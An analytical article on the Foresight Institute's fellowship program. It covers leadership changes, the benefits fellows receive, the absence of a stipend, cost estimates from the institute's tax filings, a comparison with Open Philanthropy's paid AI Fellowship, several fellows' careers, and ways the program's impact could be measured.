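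Karolina Eklöw joined the Foresight Institute as chief operating officer in 2025, and the World Economic Forum's *Karolina Eklöw* describes her as running the fellowship and $5 million in grants. In June 2026, the institute's *About* listed Lydia La Roux as program manager for events and the fellowship.

Duettmann was president and CEO until October 2026 and now sits on the board of directors, according to the Foresight Institute. Her biography on its website gives no reason for the change and names no successor. If Christine Peterson has taken over as interim president, her profile on the site, *Christine Peterson*, had not been updated by November 11, when it still called her "Co-founder and former President."

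The change has not visibly affected the fellowship so far. Applications for 2027 had closed more than two months before Duettmann stepped down, and in December Foresight still described the program as a year of introductions, events and career advice.

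## What fellows receive, what it costs and how to judge the results

The introductions are probably the hardest part of the fellowship year for a young researcher to get elsewhere. Foresight connects fellows with senior scientists, funders and other mentors. It lists John Hallman of OpenAI, Andrew Trask of OpenMined and two people from Protocol Labs among the mentors. Foresight also pays for each fellow to travel to one technical workshop and one Vision Weekend, its conference for the whole community. Fellows join a seminar group, where they can present their own work. Zihao Ou gave a fellow seminar on making tissue transparent, and Nora Ammann gave one on "resilience for the age of intelligence." Fellows also get quarterly career calls and priority access to the AI Nodes, Foresight's hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Afterwards they join an alumni community.

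The Nodes are the newest part of the offer. In July 2024, the Foresight Institute (2024) listed everything else except the alumni community, though it mentioned networking with alumni. Priority access to the Nodes is worth little to a fellow who lives far from both cities.

Foresight sets no minimum amount of work, which suits people with demanding jobs. Fellows put in different amounts of work, so members of the same class can benefit to very different degrees. One might meet an investor and present at a workshop, while another gains little besides a credential to list on a résumé.

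### Whether fellows have ever received a stipend

Foresight does not appear to have ever offered a stipend. *Apply to the 2021 Foresight Fellowship* and *Apply to Foresight's 2023 Fellowship Program* both promised fellows support "while they continue to work in their existing career." In its LessWrong appeal late in 2023, the Foresight Institute (2023) asked donors to fund small seed grants for fellows. Until then it had been matching fellows with outside funders, which it considered less efficient than paying them directly. Some applicants had evidently asked for funding.

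Foresight's tax return for 2022 leaves a little room for doubt about whether fellows are paid. According to Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, Foresight paid $73,995 to individuals in the United States that year and reported the money under "Fellowships and Feynman Prizes." Two Feynman Prizes at $5,000 each would account for only $10,000. A nonprofit that gives individuals more than $5,000 in total is supposed to attach a breakdown, but Foresight answered "no" when asked whether it had given that much. The rest could have been other prizes, grants for workshop projects or payments to fellows. A regular stipend is unlikely, though, since Foresight would surely have mentioned one when recruiting.

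### What fellows share with everyone else

Fellows mostly receive places in programs that Foresight runs anyway. In spring 2023 Foresight had five workshops a year, two year-end festivals and a monthly salon that moved between cities, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Q1 2023 Patron Report* (2023). About fifty researchers, founders and funders came to a typical workshop. They heard talks on where a field might advance, then split into groups to write project proposals, and Foresight gave the best proposals a grant to continue. The seminar groups met online monthly, and the largest seminar that year had more than a hundred participants.

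People who aren't fellows can join many of these programs by applying or donating. In a brochure for donors, the Foresight Institute (2023) offered seminars for $240 a year and a workshop place for $10,000.

| What fellows get | How other people can get something similar |
|---|---|
| Introductions to funders, scientists and mentors | Win a Node grant, which includes access to Foresight's advisers and network |
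| A workshop, with travel | Apply for a place, or donate $10,000 a year |
| A Vision Weekend, with travel | Donate |
| A seminar group | Apply, or donate $240 a year |
| Quarterly career calls | Watch the recordings, which are free |
| Priority access to the AI Nodes | Apply for office space, computing power or a grant |

Beyond this, fellows get personal attention, free travel and a title. The arrangement is sensible because ten or even sixty fellows could not attract fifty established researchers and funders to a meeting held for the fellows' benefit, but they can join a meeting that those people already want to attend.

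### Grants and prizes

Research money comes through separate programs. Duettmann (2024), in *Partner with us on advancing high-impact technology in 2025*, put that year's AI safety grants at about $1.5 million. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on October 31, 2026, offered typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight wanted projects that use AI as their main tool and applicants who would work in person at a Node. Its staff review proposals first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. Successful applicants can also get travel to events, so they receive much of what fellows do, plus a research budget.

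It is unclear how many fellows have won these grants. Foresight's 2024 return, also on Civic Intelligence, lists nine US organizations that received research grants, including FAR AI, MATS Research and the University of Pennsylvania. Foreign recipients and individuals in the United States received another $689,500, nearly half of all the grant money. They are not named in the published figures, and fellows could easily be among them. In July 2024 the Foresight Institute announced AI safety grants to Jonas Müller and Chandler Smith, but did not call either a fellow.

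At least one fellow has won a major Foresight prize. Sergei Kalinin, from the class of 2018, won a Feynman Prize in 2022. Cheng and Barnes won the student award before they became fellows.

### What a fellow costs

Foresight's Form 990 does not show what the fellowship actually costs. For 2023, Foresight reported about $22,300 for fellowships and prizes together and $2.3 million for technology programs, according to the website Impala. Split among 60 to 78 fellows, the $22,300 would be $286 to $372 each, which might not cover one flight to San Francisco.

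The 2022 return shows why the figure is low. Foresight reported spending $73,995 on fellowships and prizes that year, exactly the amount it reported in grants to US individuals. The remaining $1,653,837 of program spending, including staff, travel and events, is listed under technology programs. The fellowship line therefore covers only cash paid to individuals, some of it prize money, and leaves out nearly everything a fellow receives. The 2023 figure almost certainly has the same problem. Dividing the $2.3 million by the number of fellows would instead overstate the cost per fellow, because that total includes grants and workshops that mostly served other people.

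For 2024, Foresight reported all its programs as a single item of $3.1 million. The Foresight Institute's audited accounts for that year have no line for fellowship spending either, but together with the return they allow a rough estimate:

- **Travel.** Foresight's programs spent $62,453 on travel in 2024. If all of it went to the 43 fellows, each cost about $1,450 for two trips. Speakers and staff presumably used some of the money, so the true figure may be lower, unless Foresight recorded some fellows' trips elsewhere.
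- **Places at events.** These cost Foresight little extra. Its events brought in $580,641 and had direct expenses of $610,730, so they nearly paid for themselves before staff time.
- **Staff.** In 2026 the Foresight Institute listed one program manager for both events and the fellowship. If such a person costs $100,000 a year and spends half of it on 43 fellows, that adds about $1,160 each.

This comes to roughly $2,600 per fellow. The salary is an assumption and the total could easily be off by a factor of two, but it is much more accurate than $372.

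At the end of 2024, Foresight also held $340,865 that donors had given specifically for the fellowship. At $2,600 per fellow, that would pay for three more classes of the same size. Either a lack of money was no longer keeping the program small, or the donors wanted to fund something more expensive, such as seed grants.

### The paid alternative

In 2018, the year of Foresight's second class, Open Philanthropy chose seven doctoral students from more than 180 applicants (fewer than 4%) for its first AI Fellowship. It expected to spend about $1,245,000 on them over five years, or roughly $36,000 per student per year. Open Philanthropy wanted technically strong students who would make the long-term effects of AI central to their research, and it left them free to decide which research was most useful. It also planned one or two gatherings a year for them to meet each other and other researchers.

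The main advantage of this design is that it gives students time. A student with five years of funding can work on a subject that their supervisor has no grant for, while a Foresight Fellow has to fit any new project around an existing job. Unpaid programs also favor people who already have a salary, since someone who wants to leave a safe job for an unusual field may need introductions but also needs an income.

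Many of Foresight's fellows are not in that position. A company founder may have more use for one interested investor than for a stipend, and a professor already has a salary. The low cost also allows Foresight to take more chances, though nobody seems to know how often a fellow meets someone who changes the course of their work. If this happens to one fellow in twenty, then at $2,600 per fellow each such success costs $52,000, less than a third of the cost of one Open Philanthropy fellowship. If it happens to one in two hundred, each success costs $520,000 and the program looks like a poor use of money.

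Foresight could also take a middle course and give each fellow a small grant. Duettmann wrote in 2024 that people with new ideas in biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology often need no more than $10,000 to get started, and that neither universities nor companies are equipped to provide it. Giving every fellow $10,000 that year would have cost $430,000, not much more than the donations Foresight was already holding for the fellowship. She instead announced a separate grant program for those fields. That may be the better choice, since not every fellow needs money and some people who do are not fellows. But if $10,000 is so often what people need to get started, it is hard to believe that a fellowship works best without it.

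### Four fellows, before and after

Kalinin became a fellow in 2018, after many years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and won the Feynman Prize four years later. The prize shows that Foresight picked a very good scientist, but not that the fellowship helped him, since he was already very good when he was picked. It also isn't independent evidence, because Foresight awards it.

Lewis Hammond was a 2023 fellow in the track now called secure AI. He was already research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The Foresight Institute named his work on cooperative AI as a highlight of the class. In 2025 he was the lead author of a long report on the risks that arise when many advanced AI systems interact. He worked on much the same problem before, during and after the fellowship. He may have met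 useful people through Foresight, but he might have done the same work without them.

Patrick Finley, also a 2023 fellow, is a better example for Foresight because it gave him real help with his own project. Foresight became a partner in his competition for self-landing rockets. In its appeal that year, it asked donors to sponsor prizes for intermediate steps, such as firing an engine with adjustable thrust or hovering on a tether. It is unclear how much money the appeal raised.

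In July 2024, the Foresight Institute congratulated Oluseun Taiwo, whose company, Solideon, had attracted more money than it sought in an early funding round. The fellowship promises introductions to investors, so it could have helped. But Foresight did not say that it had introduced him to any of the investors, and founders find investors in many other ways.

### Evidence that would settle it

Foresight requires applicants to have "a history of academic or professional success," and in 2024 it turned down about nine in ten of them. A group chosen that way will produce impressive alumni even if the program has no effect on them. The same is true of paid fellowships. For example, Noam Brown had already created Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, when Open Philanthropy selected him for a fellowship.

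Foresight argues that a network, an exchange of knowledge and a platform matter most when they come early. That is plausible, because a first grant makes the next one easier to get, and a researcher in an unfashionable field may know nobody who could provide the first. In one of three unsigned testimonials in the LessWrong appeal, a fellow wrote that "the network and prestige has helped with fundraising and partnership development." Foresight chose that quotation to raise money, so it is weak evidence about the typical fellow, but it suggests that the program's prestige could help fellows too. If prestige helps as much as the introductions do, the benefit depends on funders recognizing the fellowship's name, and accepting many more fellows might weaken that benefit.

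The Foresight Institute's website has a feedback form with the question "Did our work make a difference for you?" The institute does not seem to have published the answers, and there appears to be no independent evaluation of the fellowship. Published criticism is also hard to find, probably because few outsiders have taken much notice of the program.

Foresight could start by recording every introduction in a spreadsheet and asking both people a year later what came of it. This would show whether fellows get one useful contact each or almost none, but not whether they would have met those people anyway.

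Foresight could estimate the fellowship's effect by comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. It must have plenty of these applicants, as it wrote in 2023 that more people deserved a fellowship than it could accept. But its classes are small. If 20% of the near-misses and 30% of the fellows won new funding within two years, a large effect for such a cheap program, a study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many fellows would fill nearly seven classes the size of 2024's. Choosing fellows at random from the candidates closest to the cutoff would make the comparison fairer, but Foresight would still have to wait years for an answer.
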